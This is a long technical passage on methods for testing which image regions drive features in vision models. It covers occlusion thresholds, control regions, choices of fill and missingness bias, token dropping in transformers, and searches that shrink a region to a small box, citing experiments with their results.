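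Some SAEs make a zero activation harder to interpret. *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues, 2026) studies a driving model with an encoder that keeps only the $k$ largest latents and sets the rest to zero. A latent can then switch off because the fill raised other latents and pushed it out of the top $k$, even if its own evidence is intact. A control region filled in the same way would catch some of these cases. Reading the latent's value before the top-$k$ step would avoid the problem.

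*Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (2020) describes another common rule, setting the threshold at a percentile of the neuron's own activations. At the 99th percentile, a neuron counts as on only at the strongest one percent of positions in a reference collection, so a moderate drop is enough to switch it off. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (2023) reports that a neuron's explanation changes with the threshold and that a high threshold gives only a partial view of what the neuron responds to. A region test at a high threshold tests for whatever pushes the feature to its top values, which may be more than it takes to turn the feature on.

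The researcher should fix the threshold before seeing any altered images, since it's nearly always possible to find one afterwards that makes a favoured region pass. A graded measure, such as the share of activation lost, also helps because a yes-or-no measure can hide an effect. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (Huang, 2026) shows this with experiments that zeroed single attention heads in GPT-2 small, an early language model. The model already got every arithmetic question wrong, so no intervention could lower its accuracy. On a word-copying task it was right 99.5 percent of the time, and zeroing a head could make it much less confident without changing its answer. In both cases, the log-probability of the right answer still changed. A feature far above its threshold resembles the copying case, because it can lose half its activation and still count as on.

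### Control regions

Covering any part of an image can change a model's output. *Seeing the Edit* (2026) measured this effect in models that judge whether an image has been edited. One of them cites the region on which it bases its verdict. When the researchers filled that region from its surroundings, the verdict changed in 76.6 percent of cases on edited images. As a control, they filled a region of the same shape at a random place, and the verdict still changed in 36.9 percent of cases. The difference of 39.7 points is the cited region's own contribution. The experiment tested verdicts rather than internal features, but a feature deep in the same kind of network is computed from the same altered pixels.

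The experiment also re-saved the image with nothing removed, to measure the effect of the file handling alone. It left out images in which the cited region covered more than half the picture, because large regions leave little room for a fair control. This reduced the sample for this model from 651 images to 397.

A control has to match the tested region in size, because altering a larger area does more damage. In *Grounding Image Composition with Label-Conditioned Visual Evidence*, blurring a random area the same size as the human-marked region lowered the class score by 0.16 on average, while blurring the whole image lowered it by 2.31. The evidence that the marked regions matter is that blurring them had a much larger effect than blurring random areas of equal size.

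The control should be similar to the region in detail as well as size. Blurring clear sky changes almost nothing, so a control that lands on sky is too easy to beat. It should also be clear whether the control could have covered the reading point. Each token keeps much of the information from its own patch, so a region that includes the patch under the reading point has an advantage over controls that never include it. Comparing that region with neighbouring patches is a harder test.

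Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, combine several of these controls in experiments that replace a classifier's internal states. They compare the region of a visual cue with neighbouring and random regions. They also make a sham edit, which sends the image through the same editing steps but preserves the cue. For example, if the cue is a land background behind a bird, they swap in a different land background. An effect that also appears after the sham edit comes from the editing.

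One random control per image gives a noisy estimate. Han and Kim (2026), in *Ablation-Corrected Evaluation of Attribution Maps in Echocardiographic Ejection-Fraction Models*, checked how noisy. Their models watch an ultrasound video of a heart and estimate what share of its blood the main chamber pumps out with each beat. The researchers replaced the chamber with pixels sampled from elsewhere in the scan, did the same to an equal area outside it, and subtracted the second effect from the first. For each video they ran two independent batches, $A$ and $B$, of three random draws each, and computed the reliability

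$$\lambda = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(A, B)}{\mathrm{Var}\big((A+B)/2\big)}.$$

$\lambda$ would be near 0 if the measured differences between videos were pure noise, since the two batches would then be unrelated, and 1 if the batches agreed perfectly. Han and Kim obtained values from 0.90 to 0.98, so six draws per video were enough in their setting.

Their study also shows how a badly chosen region can produce a false negative. Experts had traced the chamber in only two frames of each video. When the researchers replaced the chamber in those two frames, one model's estimate moved by 0.0173, compared with 0.0182 for the control. When they replaced it in all 32 frames, the estimate moved twice as much as with the control. The two-frame test alone would have wrongly suggested that the model ignored the chamber, because the other 30 frames supplied the same evidence. A photograph can contain the same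 kind of redundancy, as with the two dogs, and a control region doesn't prevent the resulting false negative.

With enough control draws, a researcher can also estimate how often a random choice has as large an effect as the tested one. If $k$ of $B$ controls match or exceed the tested effect, the estimated probability is $p = (k+1)/(B+1)$. Huang drew 1,000 random sets of five attention heads and found none whose removal hurt the copying task as much as removing the five selected heads, which gives $p \approx 0.001$. With only five control regions, $p$ can't go below 1/6, so a single image is weak evidence and the test needs many images. Huang also selected the heads on one half of the examples and tested them on the other half. The same precaution applies to anyone who picks features, thresholds or regions by looking at results.

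### Blurring aircraft

*Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* applies most of this procedure to real latents. The experiment recorded each latent's own activation as well as the classifier's output, so it includes a removal test on the features themselves.

The model is ConvNeXt-Tiny, a convolutional network that the author trained to sort photographs of aircraft into 70 families. It classified 92.2 percent of the test images correctly. Its last feature stage divides each photograph into a 7 by 7 grid, and the author trained an SAE with 8,192 latents on the vectors at the grid positions. From the 100 latents with the strongest top activations, the author picked eight by eye. They respond mainly to things like landing gear, cabin windows, old cockpits and the struts between a biplane's wings.

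For each latent, the test used the 50 patches in the test set where that latent was most active, for 400 trials in all. Each trial had four altered images. One had a blur over the target patch, and another had a blur over the 3 by 3 neighbourhood around it. The other two had the same blurs centred on a random patch elsewhere in the photograph. The author always read the latent at the target position and set no threshold, so the results for the latents are average drops in activity.

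| Average over eight latents | Target patch | Random patch | Target 3×3 | Random 3×3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drop in the latent | 0.310 | 0.033 | 1.578 | 0.286 |
| Drop in the score of the correct class | 0.478 | 0.080 | 4.503 | 1.074 |
| Predicted class changed | 1.5% | 0.5% | 22.0% | 4.5% |

Blurring the target patch lowered the latent about nine times as much as blurring a random patch. Blurring the neighbourhood lowered it five times as much again. At this depth a unit's receptive field extends well beyond its own square of the grid, so the neighbouring squares hold much of the evidence. For example, blurring the target patch lowered the latent for windows on business jets by 0.132, against 0.070 for a random patch. Blurring the neighbourhood lowered it by 1.625, against 0.372 for a random neighbourhood. A row of windows runs across several squares, which may be why blurring one square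 did so little.

It is harder to tell whether the blur switched any latent off, because the paper reports the original activations only after rescaling them to a maximum of 1, but reports the drops in the latents' own units. A drop of 1.578 could be most of a latent's activation or a modest part of it.

The random controls are reasonable but imperfect. The random patch is never the target patch, so only the target could cover the reading point. The paper mentions no rule to keep the random neighbourhood away from the target. If the draws were uniform, about one in six would have covered a target in the interior of the grid. That would inflate the control's drop of 0.286, and the real gap would be larger than the table shows. But the grid's border cuts off some neighbourhoods, so a random one would cover 7.4 squares on average, compared with nine for a target in the interior, which slightly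 favours the target. These flaws probably don't explain a fivefold gap, but repeated draws of equal area that didn't overlap the target would have settled the question.

The study covers one network, one layer, one SAE and one fill. The author chose the eight latents because they looked interpretable, and tested them only where they were most active, so the results may not carry over to the other 8,184 latents or to weaker activations. The experiment also has no keep test, so it doesn't show whether the neighbourhood alone would activate the latent.

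### Zeroing the same latents

The larger blur changed the predicted class in 88 of 400 trials, but the latents don't seem to drive the classifier's decisions. When the author left the photographs intact and set each latent to zero inside the network, the predicted class didn't change in any trial.

Zeroing a latent at its strongest position lowered the correct class's score by 0.007 on average. The network averages the 49 positions before it classifies, so one position has little weight. Zeroing the latent at all 49 positions lowered the score by 0.098, about 2 percent of the 4.503 drop from the neighbourhood blur. The largest effect for any latent was 0.237, for one that fires around the wings and engines of Boeing 747s.

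As a control, the author zeroed a randomly chosen latent, which had almost no effect. This control is weak because most latents in an SAE are already zero on any given patch, so zeroing one at random usually changes nothing. A better control would be to zero another latent that is equally active on the same patch.

The two halves of the experiment are consistent because the region's effect on the feature is separate from the feature's effect on the output. Blurring a region changes everything the model computes from those pixels. If a region supports 45 latents that each add 0.1 to the correct class's score, blurring it lowers the score by 4.5, while zeroing one latent lowers it by 0.1. Even if the latent under study had no effect on the score, the blur would still lower it by 4.4.

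For individual latents, the size of the activation drop also doesn't predict how often the predicted class changes. The neighbourhood blur caused its two largest drops in the latent for airliner windows and in one for the rear landing gear of Boeing 737s, but it changed the class in only 12 and 4 percent of their trials, respectively. For a latent that responds to the fairings under the wing, the drop was smaller, but the class changed in 54 percent of trials. Raw drops aren't strictly comparable between latents with different scales.

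Zeroing a single latent can change a prediction in other models. Stevens and colleagues suppressed a "blue feathers" latent in CLIP while it processed a picture of a blue jay, and the prediction changed to Clark's nutcracker, a similar bird without the blue. This is a chosen example, so it doesn't show how often zeroing one latent changes a prediction.

The zeroing has to be done carefully as well. An SAE never rebuilds the model's vector exactly, and swapping in the rebuilt version can itself change the output. The aircraft study dealt with this by comparing each result with a run on the rebuilt vector with no latent suppressed. Stevens and colleagues add the reconstruction error back in. If $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ is the rebuilt vector and $\hat{\mathbf{x}}'$ is the rebuilt vector with latent $k$ at zero, the edited vector is

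$$\mathbf{x}' = (\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}) + \hat{\mathbf{x}}' = \mathbf{x} - f_k(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{w}_k,$$

where $f_k(\mathbf{x})$ is the latent's activation and $\mathbf{w}_k$ is the direction that the decoder assigns to it. Everything else in $\mathbf{x}$ stays the same. Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026), in *From Activation to Intervention*, edit latents in the same way, and they point out that a changed class still doesn't reveal which visual property the latent represents.

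A mistake in the code can also remove the wrong thing. Huang audited an existing program that was supposed to zero one attention head, and found that it applied the zeroing after the network had mixed the heads together. None of the five heads that the faulty version ranked as most important were in the corrected version's top five.

Gagvani and colleagues measured both links for the same latents in their driving model. They edited the camera image, for example by turning a green traffic light red or adding a stop sign, and recorded how much each latent changed. They also raised each latent directly and recorded the change in braking. If a latent that rises at a red light also causes braking, the two changes should have the same sign. The signs matched in 61 percent of cases, compared with about 50 percent expected by chance. The correlation between the two changes was 0.172, so a latent's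 response to the image accounted for only about 3 percent of the variation in its effect on braking.

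## What should replace the removed pixels?

A vision model needs a value for every pixel, so a researcher who removes part of a photograph must fill the gap with something. No colour or pattern is equivalent to missing input. Every fill removes some of the region's evidence, may leave some behind, and adds something new, even if it's only the outline of a box.

### Flat colour, noise and blur

In *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, Fong and Vedaldi (2017) searched for the smallest area of an image whose removal lowered a classifier's score. They tried replacing that area with an average colour, with random noise, and with a blurred copy of itself. Each pixel $u$ had a mask value $m(u)$ between 0 and 1, and for the first two fills the altered image was

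$$x'(u) = m(u)\,x(u) + \big(1 - m(u)\big)\,b(u).$$

A pixel with $m(u) = 1$ keeps its original value, and a pixel with $m(u) = 0$ takes the fill's value $b(u)$. For blur, the mask set how strongly each pixel was blurred, up to a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 10 pixels.

A flat colour removes all texture, lines and shapes inside the region. It also removes the region's colour, unless that colour was already close to the fill, as when a grey fill replaces a grey elephant. But it also adds a perfectly smooth surface and a sharp border. If the surrounding sky has a brightness of 0.8 and the fill has 0.45, the border is a step of 0.35, which is stronger than any other edge in that part of the sky.

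Noise gives each removed pixel an independent random value. Suppose brightness runs from 0 to 1 and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.2. The average over a 16 × 16 pixel patch then has a standard deviation of only 0.2/16 = 0.0125, so a feature that depends on average colour gets nearly the same input as from a flat fill. But neighbouring pixels differ by about 0.23 on average, compared with almost nothing on a smooth wall, and a feature for gravel or fur may respond to that grain.

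Blur removes fine detail and leaves coarse layout and colour. A Gaussian blur with standard deviation $\sigma$ multiplies the contrast of stripes that repeat every $p$ pixels by

$$e^{-2\pi^2\sigma^2/p^2}.$$

After a Gaussian blur with $\sigma = 10$ pixels, stripes that repeat every 20 pixels keep 0.7 percent of their contrast, those repeating every 50 pixels keep 45 percent, and those repeating every 100 pixels keep 82 percent. The average colour of a large region hardly changes.

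The table shows what to expect for four kinds of feature when the removed region contained all the evidence for the feature, so a perfect removal would switch it off. The last column is for replacement pixels generated by a model to match the surroundings.

| Feature responds to | Mean colour | Noise | Blur | Generated content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow stripes | off | usually off | off | on if the generator continues the stripes |
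| A blue surface | off | off | stays on | on if the surroundings suggest blue |
| Grainy texture | off | may stay on | off | on if the surroundings are grainy |
| A sharp straight edge | may stay on because of the border | may stay on | weaker, with a fainter border | usually off |

If a researcher blurred the bird and CLIP's "blue feathers" latent stayed on, that would be little evidence either way about whether the bird caused it, because blurring keeps much of the bird's colour. If the latent stayed on when the researcher filled the region with a mean colour instead, that would be real evidence that the bird wasn't the cause.

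In a keep test, the fill covers most of the picture, so any effect the fill itself has on the feature matters more. The usual check is to fill the whole image and confirm that the feature stays off. This would detect a texture feature that responds to noise, but not an edge feature that responds to the border of the filled area, because a completely filled image has no such border. Placing a filled box in photographs where the feature is normally off would reveal that problem.

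### Lost evidence or a strange image?

The main objection to region tests is that a feature may switch off because the altered image looks unlike anything in the model's training data, even if the region held no evidence for the feature.

In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured how much accuracy a network can lose because altered images look unfamiliar. They replaced a random 90 percent of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the mean colour, and the accuracy of ResNet-50 fell from 76.68 percent to 0.5 percent. New copies of the network trained from scratch on images altered in the same way reached 63.53 percent. The remaining pixels therefore still held most of the information the network needed, and the original drop came largely from the unfamiliar look of the images.

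ROAR, short for "remove and retrain", is a procedure for comparing saliency methods. It replaces the pixels that a method ranks highest, in both the training and test images, and trains a new network on the modified training images. The better the ranking, the more accuracy the new network should lose.

ROAR can't fix a region test on an internal feature, because it retrains the network, and the retrained network may not have a neuron that matches the one under study. Even for a classifier's output, the network being tested is not the one that produced the ranking, as Hooker and colleagues acknowledge.

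Retraining can also hide what the original model depended on, as Hooker and colleagues' demonstration on artificial data shows. Each example had 16 variables that shared a strong random disturbance, and only four of them carried information about the label. Removing the other 12 quickly damaged a linear model's performance without retraining, but a retrained model performed as well as before. Hooker and colleagues count the damage as a failure of the test without retraining. But a least-squares model would normally give those 12 variables some weight, because they help it estimate the shared disturbance and subtract it. The original model did depend on them, even though a new model could manage without them. A region test is meant to measure what the original model depends on, so part of the damage is a correct result.

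### Missingness bias

In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) blacked out patches 16 pixels wide in 10,000 ImageNet photographs and examined the resulting mistakes. ResNet-50 classified a picture of a flatworm as "crossword puzzle", "jigsaw puzzle" or "cliff dwelling", depending on which patches were black. A random scatter of black squares looks something like a crossword. Across the whole set, blacking out half of each picture shifted the predictions towards a few unrelated classes, such as mazes, crosswords and cartons.

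Missingness bias means that the model responds to the fill when it should respond to what remains of the picture. ResNet-50's answers changed quickly even when the least important patches were removed first. Once a quarter of the image was black, the new answers were largely unrelated to the original ones.

The same problem can affect a neuron in the same network. If black squares push the activity in its layer towards "crossword", a dog neuron may stop firing wherever the squares are placed. Blacking out control regions adds similar squares, so subtracting the effect helps, but only if the squares themselves lower the neuron's activation by about the same amount in both places.

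Changing the replacement colour didn't remove the bias. Results were similar with the dataset's mean colour, one random colour per image, and a random colour for each pixel. Larger patches reduced the effect somewhat.

Blur also reduced it, but Jain and colleagues could still roughly make out what was in a completely blurred photograph. Their filter had a stated standard deviation of 10 pixels but was only 21 pixels wide, which cut off the Gaussian at about one standard deviation on each side. It therefore blurred about as much as a full Gaussian with a standard deviation between 5 and 6 pixels. Studies that use blur should report the filter's width as well as its standard deviation.

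The bias can also make different explanations impossible to tell apart. LIME, a widely used tool, scores each region by blanking out random sets of regions and fitting a linear model to the classifier's outputs. Jain and colleagues ran it with eight fill colours. For ResNet-50, the top-ranked regions under two colours agreed little more than random choices would. Blacking out the regions that LIME ranked highest changed the predictions about as fast as blacking out random ones.

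### The shape of the hole

The outline of the filled region can also reveal information about the image's class. In *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) trained a network only on the masks from saliency methods, which are black and white images showing which pixels to remove. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, the network predicted the right class almost 80 percent of the time from one method's masks, compared with 85 percent for a network given the full images.

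They separate the two sources of information with an identity. Let $C$ be the class, $M$ the mask and $x'$ the altered image, and let $I$ be mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another:

$$I(x';C) = I(C;x' \mid M) + I(C;M) - I(C;M \mid x').$$

The first term on the right is the information the altered image gives about the class when the mask is already known. The second is the information the mask gives about the class by itself, and the third is what the mask adds when the altered image is already known. If the mask is plainly visible in the altered image, the third term is zero and all the mask's information about the class leaks into the result. A mean-colour fill nearly meets this condition, because a small network could identify the replaced pixels with almost no errors.

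The same leak can occur in a region test. Filling in a dog with grey along its exact outline leaves a dog-shaped patch, and a feature that responds to the shape of a dog may still fire. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) notes more generally that replacing pixels with a fixed value doesn't necessarily remove information. A rectangle that extends past the dog would hide its shape but also remove some background.

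Rong and colleagues proposed a fill that is harder to notice. It sets each missing pixel to a weighted average of its eight neighbours, with weights of 1/6 for the four direct neighbours and 1/12 for the four diagonal ones. Where neighbouring pixels are also missing, the method solves for their values together. It then adds a little noise to hide the pattern. The fill blends into its surroundings without a sharp border, but in a large box it becomes a smooth haze, which is unusual in a photograph.

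They tested this fill on eight saliency methods by ranking them twice, once removing the most important pixels first and once removing the least important first. With the mean-colour fill and retraining, the correlation between the two rankings was −0.01, so which methods looked good depended on the removal order. With the new fill, the correlation was 0.61. The new fill also made retraining matter much less, raising the correlation between rankings with and without retraining from 0.15 to 0.84 in one order and from 0.09 to 0.94 in the other. They named the procedure without retraining ROAD, for "remove and debias".

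ROAR and ROAD scores both depend on the shape of the removed area. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) smoothed saliency maps without using the model or the image, so the smoothing couldn't add any information about the model. It still improved ROAR scores in 76 of 81 comparisons and ROAD scores in 78 of 81. They attribute this to the benchmarks favoring blurry, connected masks.

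A scattered pixel is easy to guess from its neighbours, so removing it destroys little information. In a comparison of two random masks, a network retrained on bird photographs with half the pixels missing reached 71 percent accuracy when the missing pixels were scattered, but only 28 percent when they formed one rectangle. With 90 percent missing, the figures were 62 and 5 percent. If the network hasn't been retrained, scattered holes can also disturb it more than an orderly gap does, because the pattern of holes adds information of its own, according to *Trustworthy Machine Learning*. For both reasons, a compact region is the better choice for a region test.

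### Content from other images and generated content

One way to avoid grey boxes is to paste in part of another photograph. The patch has natural colours and textures and removes the original evidence completely, but it also adds new objects and usually a visible seam. The cardiac ultrasound study used a mild version of this method, replacing the heart chamber with pixels sampled from elsewhere in the scan. In ordinary photographs, a single patch might contain what the feature detects, so the researcher should average the results over many patches.

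A generative model can produce a patch that fits the rest of the picture. In *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation*, Chang, Creager and colleagues (2018) proposed averaging the classifier's output over plausible contents of the missing region. For a feature, the same idea gives

$$\bar z(R) = \mathbb{E}_{u_R \sim p(u_R \mid x_{\bar R})}\big[z(u_R\,x_{\bar R})\big] \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} z\big(u^{(i)}_R\,x_{\bar R}\big).$$

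Each $u^{(i)}_R$ is one version of the region, sampled from the generator conditioned on the rest of the image. Pasting from random photographs ignores the surroundings, so it takes the same average over $p(u_R)$ instead of $p(u_R \mid x_{\bar R})$.

Chang and colleagues compared mean colour, blur and noise with three fills that use the surrounding pixels: a local average and two neural networks for completing images. They looked for the smallest set of pixels that would preserve a classifier's answer, then cropped the picture to a box around those pixels and ran the classifier on the crop. Their score is lower, and so better, when the box is small and the classifier is confident. CA-GAN, one of the two networks, scored best at −0.021, compared with 0.728 for noise, 0.766 for blur and 0.836 for mean colour.

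CA-GAN did worst of the six on a second measure. Boxes around the pixels identified using CA-GAN failed to match human-drawn object boxes in 57.0 percent of images, compared with 50.8 to 53.1 percent for the three simple fills. Chang and colleagues find this unsurprising, because people draw boxes around whole objects while a classifier may need only part of one.

In another experiment, they removed random pixels from 1,000 images and found that the classifier's confidence in the right class stayed higher with the two neural networks than with the other fills. They count this as a success because random removal shouldn't erase the object. But a network that can restore an object from scattered pixels may also restore the evidence that a region test is meant to remove.

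Suppose a latent has the value 6 when a dog's snout is visible and 0 otherwise. A researcher removes the snout and has an image generator fill the gap, and it draws a new snout in 70 percent of its attempts. The average activation is 4.2, so the snout looks mostly unnecessary. If the researcher instead fills the gap with patches from random photographs, of which perhaps 1 percent contain a snout, the average is 0.06. The generator's average is high because the snout was predictable from the rest of the dog. The low average with random patches means that the latent depends on a snout being visible.

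Generated fill causes a similar problem in a keep test. Given only the dog's face, a good generator may add the body. A feature that needs both would then fire, and the face alone would wrongly appear sufficient.

### Editing out a named object

Recent image editors follow written instructions, so a researcher can ask for an object's removal without marking a region. Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues (2026) tried this in *LINE*, which presents a system for labelling neurons. The system uses a language model to propose a concept and an image generator to draw it, then scores the concept by the neuron's response to the drawings. To check some of the final labels, they used Qwen-Image-Edit-2511 to remove the labelled object from scene photographs, then measured the ResNet50 neuron's response again.

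Removing a volcano and a steam train brought the activations of the corresponding neurons close to zero. Altering or removing a barometer lowered the activation of a third neuron.

Zaigrajew and colleagues also show edits that failed. The editor sometimes left the object in place, including in two of the pictures for one neuron, and sometimes changed unrelated parts of the scene. For another neuron, the activation rose after one of six edits. When they edited larger numbers of images, they noticed that some came back at a different resolution, which they suspect artificially lowered activations. They advise people to inspect the results by hand.

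If the object survives the edit, the neuron keeps firing and a correct label may look wrong. A wrong label may look correct if the change in resolution lowers the activation. Pasting only the edited area back into the original would preserve the resolution and every other pixel, though it could create a seam and would restore the object's shadow or reflection outside that area. Using the editor to remove an unrelated object of similar size would measure how much the editing alone affects the neuron.

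### Dropping tokens

In a vision transformer, a region can be removed without any fill. Jain and colleagues did this by deleting the region's tokens before the first attention layer. The remaining tokens keep their original position codes. If the region's edge cuts through a patch, the whole token must be deleted, so the removed area may be slightly larger than the region.

The small vision transformer, ViT-S, often kept its original answer after large parts of the picture were removed. For the flatworm image, it predicted either "flatworm" or "sea slug". A new version trained with half of the tokens missing behaved much like the original, whereas the same treatment changed ResNet-50 a great deal. The original transformer could apparently handle missing tokens without being trained to.

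Jain and colleagues ran a test that comes closer to a region test. They removed the people from 21,634 everyday photographs and checked whether the model still recognised the other objects. ViT-S with dropped tokens kept its other answers more consistently than ResNet-50 with black boxes. Part of the advantage comes from the architecture, because a transformer with blacked-out pixels also showed less bias than ResNet-50, though more than a transformer with dropped tokens.

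These experiments measured predicted classes. For an internal feature, dropping tokens has two further effects. The first comes from the attention weights, which always sum to one. If token $i$ gave some of its attention to the removed region $R$, then in the first layer its weights on the remaining tokens grow to

$$A'_{ij} = \frac{A_{ij}}{1 - \sum_{k \in R} A_{ik}}.$$

Suppose a floor token gives an attention weight of 0.3 to one dog's token and 0.1 to the token of a second, half-hidden dog. Dropping the first dog's token raises the weight on the second to 0.1/0.7, or about 0.14. A latent at the floor token may stay on partly because the removal increased the second dog's influence.

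The second effect is that the researcher can't read the feature at a dropped token. If the feature peaks inside the tested region, the researcher must read it at another token or keep the peak token and fill its pixels. Dropping tokens suits a case like the "Despair" latent, where the researcher can drop the tokens covering the pills and still read the feature at the floor token.

A researcher can overwrite tokens instead of deleting them. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared four ways of doing this in *What Do Hallucinations Reveal About Multimodal Reasoning?*, a study of models that answer questions about pictures. Their method runs the model with and without its visual input and penalises words whose probability hardly depends on the picture. They judged each replacement by the quality of the model's answers on part of the MMHal-Bench benchmark.

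| Replacement for all visual tokens | Score (higher is better) |
|---|---|
| Zeros | 3.55 |
| A learned "no picture" vector | 3.48 |
| The same tokens in random order | 3.22 |
| Gaussian noise | 3.15 |

Zhao and colleagues suggest that shuffled and noisy tokens still give the model enough to attempt an interpretation. This is plausible for shuffling, which keeps every token and changes only the order. Noise contains nothing from the picture, so its low score more likely comes from what it adds. The comparison covers whole images and final answers in one model, LLaVA-1.5, and the gap between the top two scores is small. These results give some reason to avoid replacing tokens with noise, but they don't show that zeros are neutral for a single feature.

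### How to answer the objection

Researchers can guard against a misleading fill by repeating the test with several. The strict rule counts a region as necessary only if the feature switches off with every fill in a chosen set $\mathcal B$:

$$z(b_R\,x_{\bar R}) < t \quad \text{for every } b \in \mathcal B.$$

Using several fills helps most when they have different weaknesses. Suppose each of three fills wrongly switches the feature off in 20 percent of images. If their errors are independent, all three are wrong together in only 0.8 percent of images, but if the box's border causes all the errors, they fail on the same images and the figure stays at 20 percent. Black, grey and white boxes have the same borders and flat interiors, so agreement between them adds little evidence. Mean colour, blur and a generated patch make a more useful set.

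The strict rule also misses real causes. If each of the three fills independently detects a truly necessary region 80 percent of the time, all three detect it only 51 percent of the time. It therefore makes sense to report each fill's result separately. A feature that still fires when the region is blurred, but not when it is filled with the mean colour, may depend on colour or coarse layout. The researcher can test this by changing the region's colour while preserving its texture.

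Soft edges avoid a sharp border around the replaced region. If the step of 0.35 in the sky example is spread over 20 pixels, neighbouring pixels differ by less than 0.02. Fong and Vedaldi wanted smooth masks because their search exploited sharp ones. In one picture it drew swirls along the rim of a cup, and in another it put hard-edged shapes in the sky and left the pole it should have deleted. They found that flat colours and noise led to more of these artefacts than blur did. To prevent them, they built each mask from a coarse grid, smoothed it, penalised jagged outlines and shifted it by a few pixels at random during the search.

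A soft edge doesn't make the inside of the region look more natural, and it leaves a ring of half-visible pixels that may still support the feature. Restricting the search to plain boxes, which Fong and Vedaldi also tried, leaves it far fewer shapes to exploit.

More natural fills make the edited image look less strange, but a convincing generated patch may restore the evidence that was removed. Another option is to correct the model's output. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026) reports that a linear adjustment to a classifier's scores was enough to reduce missingness bias in its experiments. It also notes that nobody yet knows how the bias varies with the dataset and the architecture. The adjustment comes after the network has run, so it doesn't change the value of an internal feature. A similar correction for a latent would need images in which the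 fill covers nothing relevant, which control regions are meant to supply.

Keep tests also offer some protection. Chang and colleagues found more artefacts when searching for the smallest region to delete than for the smallest region to keep. They suggest that a disturbance can easily lower one class's score by raising any of the 999 others, while raising one particular class's score is harder. Something similar may hold for many internal features, since a strange image can suppress a feature in more ways than it can activate it. Edge and texture features are the likely exceptions, because a border or a patch of noise can activate them.

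## How does a search shrink a region to a small box?

A region test requires choosing a region, but researchers often don't know in advance which part of the image causes the feature to fire. They can search for it by repeating the keep test on smaller and smaller regions until the remaining part is small enough to recognise.

### Trimming a box

The simplest search starts with the whole image and trims its sides one pixel at a time. It keeps each trim that leaves the feature on and stops when any further trim would turn the feature off.

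```
box  = whole image
open = {left, right, top, bottom}
while open is not empty:
    for each side in open:
        trial = box with one row or column cut from that side
        if z(keep trial, fill everything else) >= t:
            box = trial
        else:
            take side out of open
return box
```

Suppose the image is 224 by 224 pixels and the feature fires only when one particular 60 by 60 patch is fully in view. The search has to cut 164 columns and 164 rows, one at a time, which takes 328 accepted trims. It also makes one failed trim on each of the four sides, so the total is 332 runs of the model.

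The code never retries a side after a failure. This is safe for a monotone feature, because any later box with that side cut lies inside the box that failed. No smaller box inside the final one can pass either, since it would lack at least one edge row or column and so fit inside one of the four boxes that failed. If the feature may not be monotone, the researcher should try all four sides again at the end.

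Bisection takes far fewer runs. To place the left edge, the researcher first cuts half the width. If the feature stays on, the researcher cuts more in the next run, and if it switches off, the researcher cuts less. The edge has 224 possible positions, so eight runs are enough to find it, and all four sides take about 32.

This saving depends on monotonicity, because bisection skips most of the boxes in between. Suppose the feature stays on with up to 40 columns removed, is off from 41 to 99, and comes back on at 100 because that cut covers something that suppressed it. One-pixel trimming stops at 40. Bisection starts with a cut of 112 columns, finds the feature on, and continues from there. The two resulting boxes differ, though both pass the keep test, and either may contain a smaller box that also passes.

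In a vision transformer, the researcher can trim whole patches instead. With patches 16 pixels wide, the search in the example takes 22 to 24 runs and gives a box 64 or 80 pixels along each side, depending on how the target lines up with the grid. A 14 by 14 grid contains only 11,025 boxes, so the researcher could test every one and find the smallest sufficient box on the grid without assuming monotonicity. Allowing edges at any pixel would raise the number of boxes to about 635 million.

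### Evidence in two places

Trimming works badly when a feature depends on two distant parts of the image. Suppose it depends on a 20 by 20 patch in the top left corner and another in the bottom right corner. Together they cover 1.6 percent of the image, but the only box that contains both is the whole image. Trimming any side cuts into one of the patches and fails the test, so the search returns the whole image.

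If either patch alone is enough to make the feature fire, the search returns a small box around one of them, and which one depends on the order of trimming. Cutting the left side first damages the top left patch, so the feature depends on the bottom right patch and the search shrinks the box around that patch. Cutting the right side first leads to the top left patch instead. Running the search several times with different starting sides would reveal the ambiguity.

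A search for the smallest box whose removal switches the feature off has the opposite problem. If the feature needs both patches, covering a corner of either one switches it off. If either patch alone can make the feature fire, the box has to reach into both, and the smallest such box covers 69 percent of the image.

### Boxes from heatmaps

In 2017, Fong and Vedaldi compared heatmaps by finding the smallest box from each that, when blurred, suppressed a classifier's score by 80, 90, 95 or 99 percent. For each heatmap, they rescaled the values to run from 0 to 1, kept the pixels above a threshold and drew the tightest box around them. They then blurred the photograph inside that box and ran the classifier, a convolutional network called GoogLeNet, on the result. They repeated this for 11 thresholds and took the smallest box that reached the required suppression. On average, the masks from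 their own search gave the smallest boxes at all four levels.

This takes at most 11 runs per heatmap, but it tries only boxes derived from the heatmap, and one stray bright spot in a corner can stretch a box across the picture. The small regions can still be informative. In a photograph that GoogLeNet labelled "chocolate sauce", Fong and Vedaldi's mask covered a spoon instead of the jar of sauce, and blurring the spoon by hand lowered the score more than blurring the jar. They suggest that the training photographs with this label show more spoons than jars.

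Dabkowski and Gal (2017), in *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers*, described two regions a search can target. The smallest sufficient region is the smallest part of the image that gives a confident classification by itself. The smallest destroying region is the smallest part whose removal prevents a confident classification. In a picture of several seals, the sufficient region showed little more than part of one seal's face with its whiskers, and the classifier was still over 90 percent confident. The destroying region was much larger, because the evidence from all the seals had to be removed.

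They looked for one mask $m$ that does well at both tasks, by minimising

$$\lambda_1\,\mathrm{TV}(m) + \lambda_2\,\mathrm{AV}(m) - \log p_{\text{keep}}(m) + \lambda_3\,p_{\text{remove}}(m)^{\lambda_4}.$$

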